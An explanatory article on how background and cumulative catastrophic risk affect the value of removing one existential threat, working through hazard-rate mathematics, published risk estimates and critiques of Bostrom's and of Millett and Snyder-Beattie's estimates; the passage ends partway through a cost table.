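# Background hazard and cumulative risk in valuing interventions against catastrophic risks

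## What do hazard, survival and cumulative risk mean?

Background risk is the catastrophic risk that remains after someone has acted against one particular threat. Economists and philosophers need the idea to value efforts to prevent human extinction, such as asteroid defence, controls on dangerous pathogens or work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the benefit of such an effort comes from the future it makes possible, and the length of that future depends on all the threats that remain. The mathematics comes from survival analysis, a branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live and engineers use to study how long machines run.

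Suppose an asteroid has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity this century, and all other dangers, such as war and engineered disease, have a combined 20% chance of doing so. If the asteroid were the only danger, a space mission to deflect it would raise humanity's chance of surviving the century from 90% to 100%. With the other dangers included, the mission raises that chance from 72% to 80%, a gain of eight percentage points instead of ten. The other dangers reduce the mission's value even more over later centuries. If they continue at 20% a century, a humanity that survives this century has only an 11% chance of surviving the next ten. The mission therefore saves some of the future, but far less than the millions of years for which the Earth may stay habitable. Calculating how much requires a few definitions.

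### From a hazard rate to a probability

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. *Survival Analysis Revisited* (Chen, 2025), a tutorial on predicting falls among elderly patients, notes that the hazard is a rate and not a probability. To work out the total risk from a hazard of 1% a month, one also needs to know how long the hazard lasts, just as one needs to know how long a car drove to work out the distance from its speed.

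Adding up the hazard rate over an interval gives the cumulative hazard, H. On a graph of the hazard rate against time, H is the area under the curve. The probability of surviving to time t is then

S(t) = exp(−H(t)),

where exp(x) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Chen derives this in a few steps. Cut the interval into very short slices. The chance of surviving one slice, for someone who has reached it, is 1 minus the hazard rate times the length of the slice. Surviving the whole interval means surviving every slice in turn, so the chances multiply. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and for a small number x the logarithm of 1 − x is very nearly −x. The logarithm of the survival probability is therefore minus the sum of all the small hazards, which is −H, and undoing the logarithm gives the formula.

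Suppose the hazard is 1% a month for a year. Then the cumulative hazard H is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, the chance of survival is exp(−0.12), or 88.7%, and the chance of a catastrophe during the year is about 11%. Adding up the monthly hazards would give 12%, and the gap grows with time. After ten years at the same hazard, H is 1.2, which is too large to be a probability, and the chance of a catastrophe is 70%.

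Many authors instead work with longer blocks of time. Period risk, r, is the probability of catastrophe within one period, such as a century, given survival to its start. Cumulative risk is the probability of at least one catastrophe across all the periods considered. If every period carries the same risk, the chance of surviving N periods is (1 − r)^N, so the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − r)^N. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) uses 20% a century as a pessimistic value and 1% as an optimistic one. Over ten centuries, these give cumulative risks of 89% and just under 10%.

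The two descriptions are consistent, since a period's risk is 1 − exp(−H), with H calculated over that period alone. However, the terminology varies. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use "cumulative risk" for the area under the hazard curve, which can be any positive number, while Thorstad uses it for the probability. Most readers would expect the term to mean the probability, so "cumulative hazard" is the safer name for the area.

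Whether humanity can survive indefinitely depends on how the hazard rate changes over time. If the rate is constant, survival decays exponentially, and the expected time remaining is always 1 divided by the hazard rate. At 1% a century that is about 10,000 years, even for a civilisation that has already lasted 10,000 years. Under any constant hazard above zero, the chance of surviving forever is zero. A falling hazard can leave some chance, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that this requires the total area under the hazard curve to be finite. If this century's risk is one in six and the hazard halves each century, the total area is twice this century's share, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is five sixths squared, or 69%. Risk can also arrive all at once, as when a single dangerous experiment cuts the survival curve in one drop. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the established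 term for this, transition risk. A plainer name is step risk, because it comes with each step forward in technology, however fast the steps follow one another. State risk, by contrast, builds up for as long as a dangerous condition lasts.

### Why hazards add and survival probabilities multiply

Engineers call a machine that stops when any one part breaks a series system. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001), a technical letter on reliability, states that the failure rate of a series system is the sum of its components' failure rates, whatever pattern each component's failures follow. Humanity facing several extinction threats is a series system in this sense, because any one catastrophe is enough to cause extinction.

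In the asteroid case, the asteroid's 10% risk over the century corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.105, and the 20% background risk corresponds to one of 0.223. These hazards add to 0.328, which gives a survival probability of exp(−0.328), or 72%. Multiplying the two separate survival probabilities, 90% and 80%, also gives 72%. The combined risk is therefore 28%. Adding the two risks gives 30% because it counts twice the futures in which both disasters would have struck. People who model several threats at once prefer hazards because they can be added without this error. Deflecting the asteroid takes 0.105 off the total hazard and leaves the background hazard of 0.223.

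That subtraction is correct only if removing one threat leaves the others unchanged. This would not hold if a world recovering from nuclear war were unable to mount a mission to divert an asteroid, a possibility raised in the literature review *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025). A forum post, *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2022), combined forecasts for separate threats as if they were independent and estimated about a 17% chance of a global catastrophe by the end of the century and a 1.9% chance of near-extinction. It says the threats are probably not independent, since one catastrophe could make another worse. Most economic models still assume independence, according to *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025).

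### Relative and absolute reductions

"A 20% reduction in risk" can be relative or absolute. A relative reduction removes a fraction of the risk, while an absolute reduction subtracts percentage points. In Thorstad's examples, a 20% relative reduction lowers a risk of 10% to 8%, and a 20-point absolute reduction lowers a risk of 30% to 10%.

The difference between relative and absolute reductions is largest where the starting risk is tiny. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite odds of 1 in 120,000 that an asteroid more than a kilometre across will hit the Earth in the coming century. Halving that risk is a large relative reduction, but it removes only 1 chance in 240,000. A 1% relative reduction in a threat with a 10% chance of killing everyone would remove 1 chance in 1,000, which is 240 times as much. The ratio would be even higher for extinction risk alone, because most asteroid impacts of that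 size would probably leave survivors.

### What most of the models assume

A survival curve gives only probabilities, and using them to value the future takes further assumptions. The Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026) sets out the standard economic form. Society's welfare is the expected sum of people's wellbeing at every future date, discounted for delay and multiplied by a survival term that equals 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. The survival term's average value at time t is S(t), the probability that humanity still exists, so each future year is weighted by that probability. If the hazard is constant, this weighting has exactly the same effect as a higher discount rate.

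Most of the models treat catastrophe as extinction. Thorstad does this partly because many of the estimates he reconstructs do, and partly because disasters that leave survivors would complicate the calculations considerably. Many definitions of existential risk also include a permanent collapse or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, after which people might still live lives of some value.

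They also add up value over everyone who will ever live, which philosophers call the total view, so a future with twice as many happy people is twice as good. On person-affecting views, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and people who never come to exist have lost nothing. Modellers also disagree about discounting. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* counts total life-years without discounting later ones, then repeats the calculations with positive and negative discount rates.

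Finally, the models rank actions by expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Someone averse to risk or to ambiguous odds might reject that ranking, as might someone who thinks that very small chances of very large gains should not settle decisions. Each of these assumptions has serious critics, and the formulas' results depend on them.

### How large are the risks?

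Natural risk is the best understood part of background hazard. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) assumed a constant natural hazard and estimated how high it could be given how long humans have lasted, without listing individual risks such as volcanoes or asteroids. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old. With an extinction hazard of 1 in 870,000 a year, a lineage would have only about a 10% chance of lasting that long, so the true hazard is probably lower. From the 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens* alone, they conclude that the hazard is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000.

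This calculation may suffer from survivorship bias, because only a lineage that has survived can do it. In the simplest model used to test for that bias, the bounds moved by less than a factor of two. A more important limit is that the method covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history, which excludes nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also relay a caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum that modern civilisation has fragilities of its own, so an old hazard may do more damage now than it did in the past.

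For the risks people create, there is no comparable track record, and the numbers are judgments. The best-known estimate comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose 2020 book *The Precipice* put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century at one in six. AI that does not share human goals accounted for more than half of that risk, at one in ten, and engineered pandemics contributed another one in 30. Ord said he meant only to convey the right order of magnitude. In a later talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he judged that the existential risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote the book and that nuclear risk had risen. The Australian Treasury lecture still quoted the one-in-six estimate in 2026.

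The other widely cited figure comes from *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), an informal survey of participants at a conference on catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19%, though the organisers advised treating the results with caution. The median estimates for individual threats included 5% for AI, 5% for weapons built by molecular nanotechnology, 4% for all wars and 2% for the worst engineered pandemic. Multiplying the survival probabilities for all the threats in the survey, except nuclear war and nuclear terrorism to avoid counting them twice, implies a combined extinction risk of about 16%. The difference from 19% may reflect threats the survey did not list, though medians from different questions need not combine to equal the overall median.

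Newer estimates still differ widely. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* polled 59 people attending a summit on existential security in February 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. People at such a summit have mostly decided already that the danger is serious, so the median is a poor guide to wider expert opinion. *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023) reports a far lower estimate from superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. They put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, defining extinction as a population of 5,000 or fewer.

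A third recent source, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), reports AI experts' forecasts of a milder catastrophe, one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030, the panel's median probability of such an event by 2100 was 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. These numbers are close to Ord's but describe a different kind of event. Most events that kill a tenth of humanity would leave the species alive, so a model that treats catastrophe as extinction cannot use the 15% without adjustment.

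The estimates cover different lengths of time, so the table converts each one into the constant yearly hazard that would produce it. The last column gives the expected time to catastrophe if that hazard never changed, an assumption few of the forecasters would make.

| Source | Event | Estimate | Hazard per year | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | Extinction from natural causes | below 1 in 870,000 a year | below 0.0001% | over 870,000 years |
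| Superforecasters, in *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* | Extinction | 1% by 2100 | 0.013% | 7,700 years |
| Ord's 2020 book | Existential catastrophe | one in six in a century | 0.18% | 550 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Extinction | 19% by 2100 | 0.23% | 440 years |
| *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 25% by 2100 | 0.39% | 260 years |

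Even the superforecasters' hazard is more than a hundred times the natural bound, so nearly all the background risk in these models is human-made. The safety leaders' hazard is thirty times higher than the superforecasters', partly because the leaders were judging a broader event. The future that the asteroid mission protects lasts an average of 7,700 years under the superforecasters' hazard and 260 years under the safety leaders'.

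## How much is it worth to remove one threat when others remain?

The simplest model for valuing the removal of a threat comes from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) gives the main proofs. In this model, every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v, and every century has the same period risk, r, of a catastrophe that ends all value.

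The present century counts only if humanity reaches its end, so it contributes v(1 − r). The next century contributes v(1 − r)², because humanity has to survive both, and so on. The future is therefore worth

W = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

This is a geometric series in which each term is the previous one multiplied by 1 − r. Its sum is the first term divided by 1 − (1 − r), which equals r. At a risk of 20% a century, the whole future is worth 4v, and at 0.1% it is worth 999v.

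Some authors use v/r instead, which is larger by v. That is the right figure at the end of a century that humanity has survived, because it adds the v from that century to the v(1 − r)/r still expected. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives both expressions for the same sum, but only v(1 − r)/r fits his definition.

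We can split the total risk into two parts, r = b + n, where b is the risk from the threat that someone wants to remove and n is the background risk. Thorstad does this in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, with b as the risk of biological catastrophe and n as the risk of all other catastrophes. The sum is exact only if the two kinds of catastrophe never strike in the same century.

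### The value of a slice of risk

Suppose an intervention removes a slice of risk from a single century. It makes a difference only if humanity reaches that century. If humanity does, the slice is the extra chance of surviving the century, and survival brings the continuation value, the expected value of the future given the risks that remain. So

gain = slice removed × chance of reaching the century × continuation value at its end.

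If each century is worth v and the risk stays constant at r per century, surviving this century is worth v/r, counting the century itself. At a 20% risk, that is 5v, so removing five percentage points from this century's risk gains 0.05 × 5v = 0.25v. The same cut made three centuries later gains only 0.13v, because humanity has a 51% chance of surviving until then.

The rule still holds when risk and value change over time. Muñoz Morán multiplies the value of each year by the chance of surviving to that year, which works for any path of risk. In one of his examples, humanity faces an extinction risk of 0.2229% a year for a century, equivalent to 20% over the century, then 0.01% a year until the universe ends after 10,000 years. An action that halves the risk for the first five years removes about 0.56 percentage points of risk in total. The expected future is about 5,100 years, so the rule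 gives a gain of roughly 28.5 years, and his full calculation gives 28.6. If the risk instead stayed at 0.2229% a year permanently, the expected future would be only about 450 years and the same action would gain about 2.5 years.

For continuous time, let u(t) be the value humanity produces per year at time t, and S(t) the probability of surviving to t. The future is worth the integral of u(t)S(t) over all future time. Lowering the hazard rate by a small amount ε for a short time dt gains

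ε dt × S(t) × C(t), where C(t) = ∫ u(s) S(s)/S(t) ds, with s running from t onwards.

S(s)/S(t) is the probability that humanity survives to s given that it has reached t, so C(t) is the continuation value. If u and the hazard rate h are constant, C = u/h.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney uses a formula of this kind in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. He multiplies p, the amount by which an intervention raises the chance that an intelligent civilisation exists a thousand years from now, by the integral of that civilisation's value times exp(−rt), where r is an annual rate and t is the number of years after the thousand-year mark. Background risk during the first thousand years reduces p, and later background risk determines r.

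Tarsney's r also includes some good events. If humanity died out and another intelligent species later evolved on Earth, the world would again have a civilisation, so saving humanity would have made less lasting difference. Most models leave this out by assuming that extinction is final.

### Removing a threat for ever, or for one century

If someone removes b permanently, the risk in every century falls from r to n. The future was worth v/r − v and is now worth v/n − v. The gain is

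v/n − v/r = v(r − n)/(nr) = vb/(nr).

If someone removes b for this century only, the slice in the rule is b and the continuation value is v/r, because the threat returns afterwards. Humanity has already reached this century, so the gain is the product of the two, vb/r.

If a threat poses a 5% risk per century and the background risk is 15%, removing the threat permanently raises the value of the future from 4v to 5.67v, a gain of 1.67v. Removing it for one century adds 0.25v. If the background risk is 0.1%, permanent removal raises the value of the future from 18.6v to 999v, a gain of about 980v, and removal for one century adds 0.98v. Lowering the background risk from 15% to 0.1% therefore makes permanent removal 588 times as valuable, but one-century removal only about four times as valuable.

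The difference becomes clear when the permanent removal is built up one century at a time. Removing b from the first century gains vb/r. Removing it from the second century as well adds vb/r times 1 − n, the chance of reaching the second century when only the background threatens the first. The third century adds (1 − n)²vb/r, and so on. The multipliers sum to 1/n, so permanent removal is worth vb/r times the expected number of centuries humanity will begin before a background catastrophe. That number is about seven at a 15% background and a thousand at 0.1%.

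Low background risk adds little to the value of removing a threat for only one century, because the threat then returns. Even with no background risk, a threat that recurs at 5% per century would leave humanity an average of 20 centuries, and removing it once would gain only v. If the threat would have disappeared after this century anyway, the gain would be vb/n, or 50v at a background risk of 0.1% per century.

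It is easy to undervalue permanent removal by using the original risk throughout. Multiplying b by the original chance of reaching each century and by the original continuation value gives vb/r². At a 15% background risk this is 1.25v, which is not far from the true gain, but at 0.1% it is 19v, about a fiftieth of the true gain. The rule for a single slice is exact, but once that slice is removed, the next must be valued in the resulting safer world.

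The formulas also apply to partial cuts, as long as the background includes the rest of the threat. Suppose an intervention permanently removes 1% of the 5% threat. Then b is 0.05 percentage points, and the other 4.95 points join the background. With other dangers at 0.1%, the gain is 0.19v, about a five-thousandth of the 980v gained from complete removal. Most real policies are much closer to the 1% cut, so 980v is a poor guide to their value.

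### How much depends on how long the effect lasts

Removing b for T centuries gives a fraction 1 − (1 − n)^T of the gain from removing it permanently. This fraction is the chance that a background catastrophe would strike within T centuries. If the background risk is 15% per century, removing b for ten centuries gives 80% of the permanent gain. If the background risk is 0.1% per century, it gives only 1%, because nearly all of the future that permanent removal would protect lies beyond the first thousand years.

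Muñoz Morán's simulations show the same pattern. If risk and value are constant, an action whose effect lasts 50 years is worth 9.5 times as much as one whose effect lasts five years. Extending the effect from 500 to 2,000 years multiplies the action's value by only about 1.5. He suspects that few effects last longer than 50 years, because politics and technology change and because someone else might have taken a similar action later. If he is right, the high values estimated for permanently removing a threat apply to few real interventions.

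When the main threat is removed permanently, even a very small background hazard affects the value of removing it. If the main threat b is much larger than the background n, the total r is nearly equal to b, and the permanent gain vb/(nr) reduces to about v/n, so halving the background roughly doubles the gain. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of economic growth under advanced AI, discusses adding a background hazard for pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and other causes, and describes the risk from AI as several orders of magnitude greater. Even a background that small should be included when valuing the permanent removal of the AI risk.

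Discounting limits this effect. If society discounts future welfare by 1% a year, even an endless and perfectly safe future is worth only about 100 years of present welfare. A background hazard of 0.001% a year would reduce that value by 0.1%. *The Economics of p(doom)* discounts future welfare, so leaving out a small background hazard would change its results little. The omission is serious in models that don't discount.

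### Aiming for lasting safety

So far the aim has been to maximise the expected value of the future, which at a constant v means maximising its expected length. Someone might instead want to maximise the chance that humanity ever reaches lasting safety, a state in which catastrophic risk is close to zero. If humanity would reach that state after surviving three more dangerous centuries, its chance of getting there is (1 − r)³.

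With the 5% threat and the 15% background, the chance of surviving all three centuries is 51.2%. Removing the threat from all three raises that chance to 61.4%, a gain of 10.2 percentage points. With a 0.1% background, the same removal raises it from 85.5% to 99.7%, a gain of 14.2 points. The table compares the two aims.

| Intervention and aim | Gain at 15% background | Gain at 0.1% background | Ratio |
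|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent removal, expected length at constant risk | 1.67v | 980v | 588 |
| One-century removal, expected length at constant risk | 0.25v | 0.98v | 3.9 |
| Removal for all three centuries, chance of lasting safety | 10.2 points | 14.2 points | 1.4 |
| One-century removal, chance of lasting safety | 3.2 points | 4.5 points | 1.4 |

In the last row, the gain is b multiplied by the chance of surviving everything in the other two centuries. That chance is 64% at the high background and 90% at the low one. Because it cannot exceed 100%, background risk can only scale the gain down from b. If humanity has a 50% chance of surviving everything else, preventing a 5% threat still adds 2.5 percentage points to its chance of safety.

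The scaling hardly matters when the risks are small. The philosopher Adam Elga considers two independent threats, which humanity has a 90% and a 99% chance of surviving. Adding a small amount to the first chance raises the chance of surviving both by only 1.1 times as much as adding the same amount to the second. He agreed with a commenter that the difference is modest when the chance of surviving each threat is above 90%.

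Removing one threat adds very little when the chance of surviving everything else is tiny. If the dangerous period lasted 50 centuries at a total risk of 20% each, removing the 5% threat from the first century would add less than one in a million to the chance of safety. At the 0.1% background, it would add more than 4,000 times as much. A large number of separate threats can have the same effect. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) considers a civilisation that must survive N independent threats and doesn't know how deadly each one is. Before it looks at any evidence, its chance of surviving each threat is 50%, so its chance of surviving them all is 1 in 2^N. With ten threats, that is 1 in 1,024. Removing one of the ten doubles the chance but adds only about a tenth of a percentage point, whereas removing a lone threat would add 50 points.

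### Which future hazard?

The two aims can lead to similar decisions, depending on what happens to risk later. Thorstad's 2022 paper includes a formula for a world that becomes safer after N dangerous centuries. In the notation used here, removing b from the first century gains

(vb/r)[1 − (1 − r)^N] + b(1 − r)^(N−1) × V,

where V is the value of the safer future. The first term is the value of the extra dangerous centuries and can never exceed v. The second is the increase in the chance of reaching safety, multiplied by what safety is worth.

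Suppose risk falls to 0.01% a century after three dangerous centuries, so that V is 9,999v. Removing the 5% threat for one century then gains about 320v if the background risk during the dangerous period is 15%, and about 450v if it is 0.1%. Almost all of either gain comes from the second term, so someone maximising the expected length of the future would value the removal almost exactly as someone maximising the chance of safety would. If risk instead stayed at 20% for ever, the removal would gain 0.25v, less than a thousandth of the 320v gained when risk falls. The assumption about later centuries therefore affects the result far more than the background risk during the dangerous period, which changes it by a factor of 1.4.

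If the hazard never falls, the value of an intervention depends on whether the aim is lasting safety or a longer future. The chance of lasting safety is then zero whatever anyone does, so even an intervention that adds several centuries to humanity's expected future can't raise that chance. Someone who values those centuries for their own sake would still want the intervention.

Much of the dispute over background risk is therefore about later centuries. Thorstad doubts that risk will fall quickly and far enough to make the second term large. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum reply to him, argues that it is wrong to assume a constant hazard. It uses the example of the 0.1% annual chance of extinction in the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change. At that rate, the chance of surviving a century is about 90%, and the chance of surviving 10,000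 years is less than 1 in 22,000. The reply argues that the first figure is plausible but the second is much too low.

One of the reply's reasons is that some dangers, such as a transition to superintelligent AI, may come only once. Another is that a benign superintelligence or the settlement of space might permanently reduce many risks together. The reply puts the chance of some development securing humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. In the three-century example, even a 5% chance that risk falls would make the one-century removal worth about 16v, compared with 0.25v if risk were certain to stay constant. Asked why the figure was not 0.5%, the author called it a subjective judgement. At 0.5% the removal would still be worth about 1.8v, so the conclusion does not depend much on the exact probability, but it does depend on how safe the later future would be.

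Calculations like this can depend on very small probabilities of enormous gains. Tarsney finds that the case for prioritising the far future often looks strong under expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends on such probabilities. Someone who won't let remote chances dominate a decision might reasonably ignore a 1-in-a-million chance of lasting safety, but the 5% in the forum reply is much harder to dismiss.

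Uncertainty about the hazard raises the expected length of the future even if the hazard never changes. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, whom the reply cites, thinks the Stern Review's rate of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. The expected future is 1,000 years at 0.1% and 10,000 years at 0.01%, so if the two rates are given equal weight, it is 5,500 years. Averaging the rates first gives 0.055% and an expected future of only about 1,800 years, which is wrong because the value of survival depends on the length of future each rate allows.

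### When threats overlap or share causes

The formulas above assume that two catastrophes never occur in the same century. Independent threats will sometimes coincide, and preventing one of them then saves nothing. With a 5% threat and a 15% background, removing the threat lowers the century's risk by 4.25 percentage points instead of 5. The gain from removing it permanently falls from 1.67v to 1.47v, and the gain from removing it for one century falls from 0.25v to 0.22v. The correction for this overlap is negligible at a background of 0.1%, and models that add hazard rates do not need it.

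Overlap matters more when threats tend to occur together. If c is the chance that both the addressed threat and a background catastrophe occur in the same century, removing the threat lowers that century's risk by b − c. If an engineered pandemic could kill everyone only during a war that would kill everyone anyway, c would equal b and preventing the pandemic would not reduce the risk.

*Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, a critique of how people study catastrophic risks, objects to treating them as nearly independent, which encourages people to ask which single threat is the biggest. If a great-power war would greatly increase the chances of both a nuclear catastrophe and an engineered pandemic, ranking those two separately misses the gain from preventing the war. Suppose preventing it would permanently remove two percentage points of the 5% threat and eight of the 15% background. The total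 risk would fall from 20% to 10%, for a gain of 5v, three times the gain from removing the 5% threat altogether.

Measures that help people survive disasters can have a similarly broad effect. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* includes a simple model in which the extinction hazard equals the rate of disasters multiplied by the chance that a disaster kills everyone. Food stores or protected refuges could reduce that chance for several kinds of disaster. An analyst who counted their effect on only one threat would undervalue them.

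Threats can share a cause even if they would strike centuries apart. Suppose humanity is equally likely to be careful or reckless with its technologies. The background risk is 0.1% a century if it is careful and 29.9% if it is reckless, so the average is still 15%. If the addressed threat is 5% in both cases, permanently removing it gains 980v in the careful case and 0.48v in the reckless one, an average of 490v. Calculating the gain from the average background risk instead would give 1.67v.

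Now suppose that only a reckless humanity faces the threat, at 10% a century. The average threat is still 5% and the average background 15%. But removing the threat now gains only 0.42v on average, because other dangers would probably destroy a reckless humanity soon afterwards. The 490v came almost entirely from protecting a careful humanity with a long future ahead of it, but here a careful humanity doesn't face the threat. The gain in expected length therefore depends heavily on whether the threat endangers humanity in the cases where it would otherwise last.

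The chance of lasting safety is less sensitive than expected length to a shared cause. With three dangerous centuries, removing the threat from all of them raises the chance of lasting safety by 10.5 percentage points if the threat is the same whether or not humanity is reckless, and by 6.4 points if only a reckless humanity faces it. The shared cause reduces this gain by about 40%, but reduces the gain in expected length by more than 99.9%.

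An intervention may also change the background risk, and when that risk is low, even a small change can greatly affect the intervention's value. Thorstad describes the worry that people could use asteroid-deflection technology to send an asteroid towards the Earth. If permanently removing the 5% threat raised a 0.1% background to 0.2%, the gain would fall from 980v to about 480v. With a 15% background, the same 0.1 percentage point increase would reduce the gain by only about 3%. The background could also fall. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that advanced AI might reduce the risk of extinction from other causes, but finds no clear reason in advance to expect a reduction rather than an increase.

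## Did published estimates leave out background risk?

Several well-known estimates of the value of preventing extinction multiply a small cut in risk by the whole of a very long future. Humanity would get that future only if it also survived every other danger. Thorstad objects that two of these estimates, one by philosopher Nick Bostrom and the other by biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, ignore this background risk. He also objects that they value cuts in cumulative risk over the whole future, when people today can mostly affect only the period risk of the next century or so. The objection about background risk holds up well against both estimates, but the one about cumulative risk rests on a misreading of Millett and Snyder-Beattie. His figures here come from the 2023 working paper, an earlier version of the article in the journal *Ethics*.

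### Bostrom's hundred million lives

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom assumes, in what he considers a conservative estimate, that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. That leaves room for 10^16 lives of about a century each. He multiplies this by a cut in existential risk of one-millionth of one percentage point, or 10^−8, to get 100 million lives.

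Thorstad accepts the multiplication but calls the claim misleading. The cut must be an absolute one in cumulative risk over the whole billion years, because only that adds a 10^−8 chance of all those lives. He then asks how safe each century must be for humanity to have even a 10^−8 chance of lasting so long. A billion years is ten million centuries, so the period risk r must satisfy

(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10^−8.

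Taking logarithms gives 10,000,000 × r ≈ 18.4, so r is about 1.8 in a million per century. The working paper gives 1.6 in a million, which would make the chance of survival about eleven times too high, but this error doesn't affect the argument. Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15% to 20% this century. Thorstad concludes that Bostrom's "small" reduction may be a fall in period risk by a factor of about 100,000.

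That conclusion depends on risk being the same in every century. If risk were 20% this century and halved every century after that, humanity would have a 65% chance of lasting the full billion years without anyone having to reduce this century's risk to near one in a million. The table uses Bostrom's population and time span to show what a cut of 10^−8 in this century's risk would gain under different assumptions about later risk.

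| Risk after this century | Expected lives gained |
|---|---|
| Stays at 20% a century | 50 |
| Stays at 1% a century | 1,000 |
| Halves every century, from 20% now | 81 million |
| None | 100 million |

Even under constant risk, Thorstad's condition is stricter than Bostrom's claim requires, because shorter futures contain people too. Lowering a constant risk from 20% to 19.6% a century would add 100 million expected lives. That change is much smaller than a 100,000-fold fall, but it still lowers risk by 0.4 percentage points in every century, whereas Bostrom's cut is a tiny fraction of one point.

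In an online discussion of Thorstad's paper, Toby Ord replied that Bostrom's estimate requires only some chance, say one in a million, that risk will fall to around one in a billion a year for reasons other than the intervention. Ord thought the real chance was much higher, and he cited the nautilus, which has survived for 500 million years, as evidence that such low hazards occur. However, the nautilus has faced none of the human-made dangers that dominate these estimates.

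A one-in-a-million chance is also too small to support the figure of 100 million lives. It would add about 63 lives to the 50 in the table's first row. A 1% chance would add about 630,000, and even certainty would add only 63 million. Ord's reply works much better for the larger estimates in Bostrom's article, which reach 10^52 lives if future minds run on computers, because one-millionth of 10^52 is still 10^46.

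Bostrom does consider later risk elsewhere in the article. He writes that anyone valuing a cut in other existential risks has to estimate the chance of "subsequent ruination", a catastrophe that strikes after humanity has reached technological maturity. He thinks this chance may be extremely low, partly because a disaster on one planet could not destroy a civilisation spread across many. But his 10^16 lives are all on Earth, so he can't use that reason to defend the 100 million figure. The figure makes no allowance for disaster over a billion years, which is very optimistic even though its population assumption is cautious.

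Thorstad's point about control is harder to answer. Risk over a billion years depends mostly on people not yet born. If this generation runs a one-in-ten risk and humanity wants an average of one in a million a century, the next hundred thousand generations would have to run no risk. Each of them would suffer only a tiny share of the harm from a catastrophe, and none could punish its successors for being reckless. Ord agreed that people who work on existential risk often neglect this problem. He has suggested a constitution for humanity that would hold each generation to a diminishing share of a finite budget of risk.

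Thorstad also adds background risk to estimates of much larger futures. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill considered a scenario in which the Milky Way holds 10^36 future lives. Thorstad spreads those lives evenly over time and finds that a constant risk of 20% a century reduces the expected number to 4 × 10^25, or four centuries' worth. This is still far more than Bostrom's 10^16, but only because the calculation assumes the galaxy is full from the start. If settling it took 100,000 years, humanity would have about 1 chance in 10^97 of surviving that long at that risk. Thorstad's third objection, population dynamics, is that such estimates assume populations near the maximum a region could support, while demographers expect Earth's population to fall.

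### A $250 billion biosecurity programme

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimated the cost of saving a year of life by reducing the risk of human extinction from disease. Their programme would bring health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards. The World Bank had put the cost of doing this at $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year and expected it to prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that it would prevent only 1% of extinctions from disease, since anyone who wanted to kill everybody would probably design a pathogen to defeat medical defences. They priced a century of this protection at about $250 billion. Their formula is

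cost per life-year = C/(N × L × R),

where C is the price, N is the number of extinction-level biological catastrophes expected in a century, L is the number of life-years lost in one, and R is the 1% reduction. For L, they supposed that humanity would otherwise keep a population of 10 billion for 1.6 million years, roughly as long as *Homo erectus* lasted. Their results use a rounded figure of 10^16 life-years.

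They estimated N in three ways. One was to take it from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 survey, whose medians were 0.05% for a natural pandemic and 2% for an engineered one.

Another method started from laboratory accidents. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific had estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that American research on potentially pandemic pathogens would accidentally start a pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and quadrupled the result to include research in other countries. They assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, a number they call somewhat arbitrary.

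Their remaining method extrapolated from the death tolls of past attacks and wars. Attacks with chemical or biological weapons become about three times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths. Extending this pattern gives a chance of about 1 in 70,000 that any one attack kills more than five billion people. They assumed that there is one attack a year and that a tenth of attacks on that scale would lead to extinction, which gives an extinction risk of about 1 in 700,000 a year. A similar calculation for wars gave about a third of that risk.

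| Model | Risk of biological extinction per century | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 |
| Laboratory | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 |
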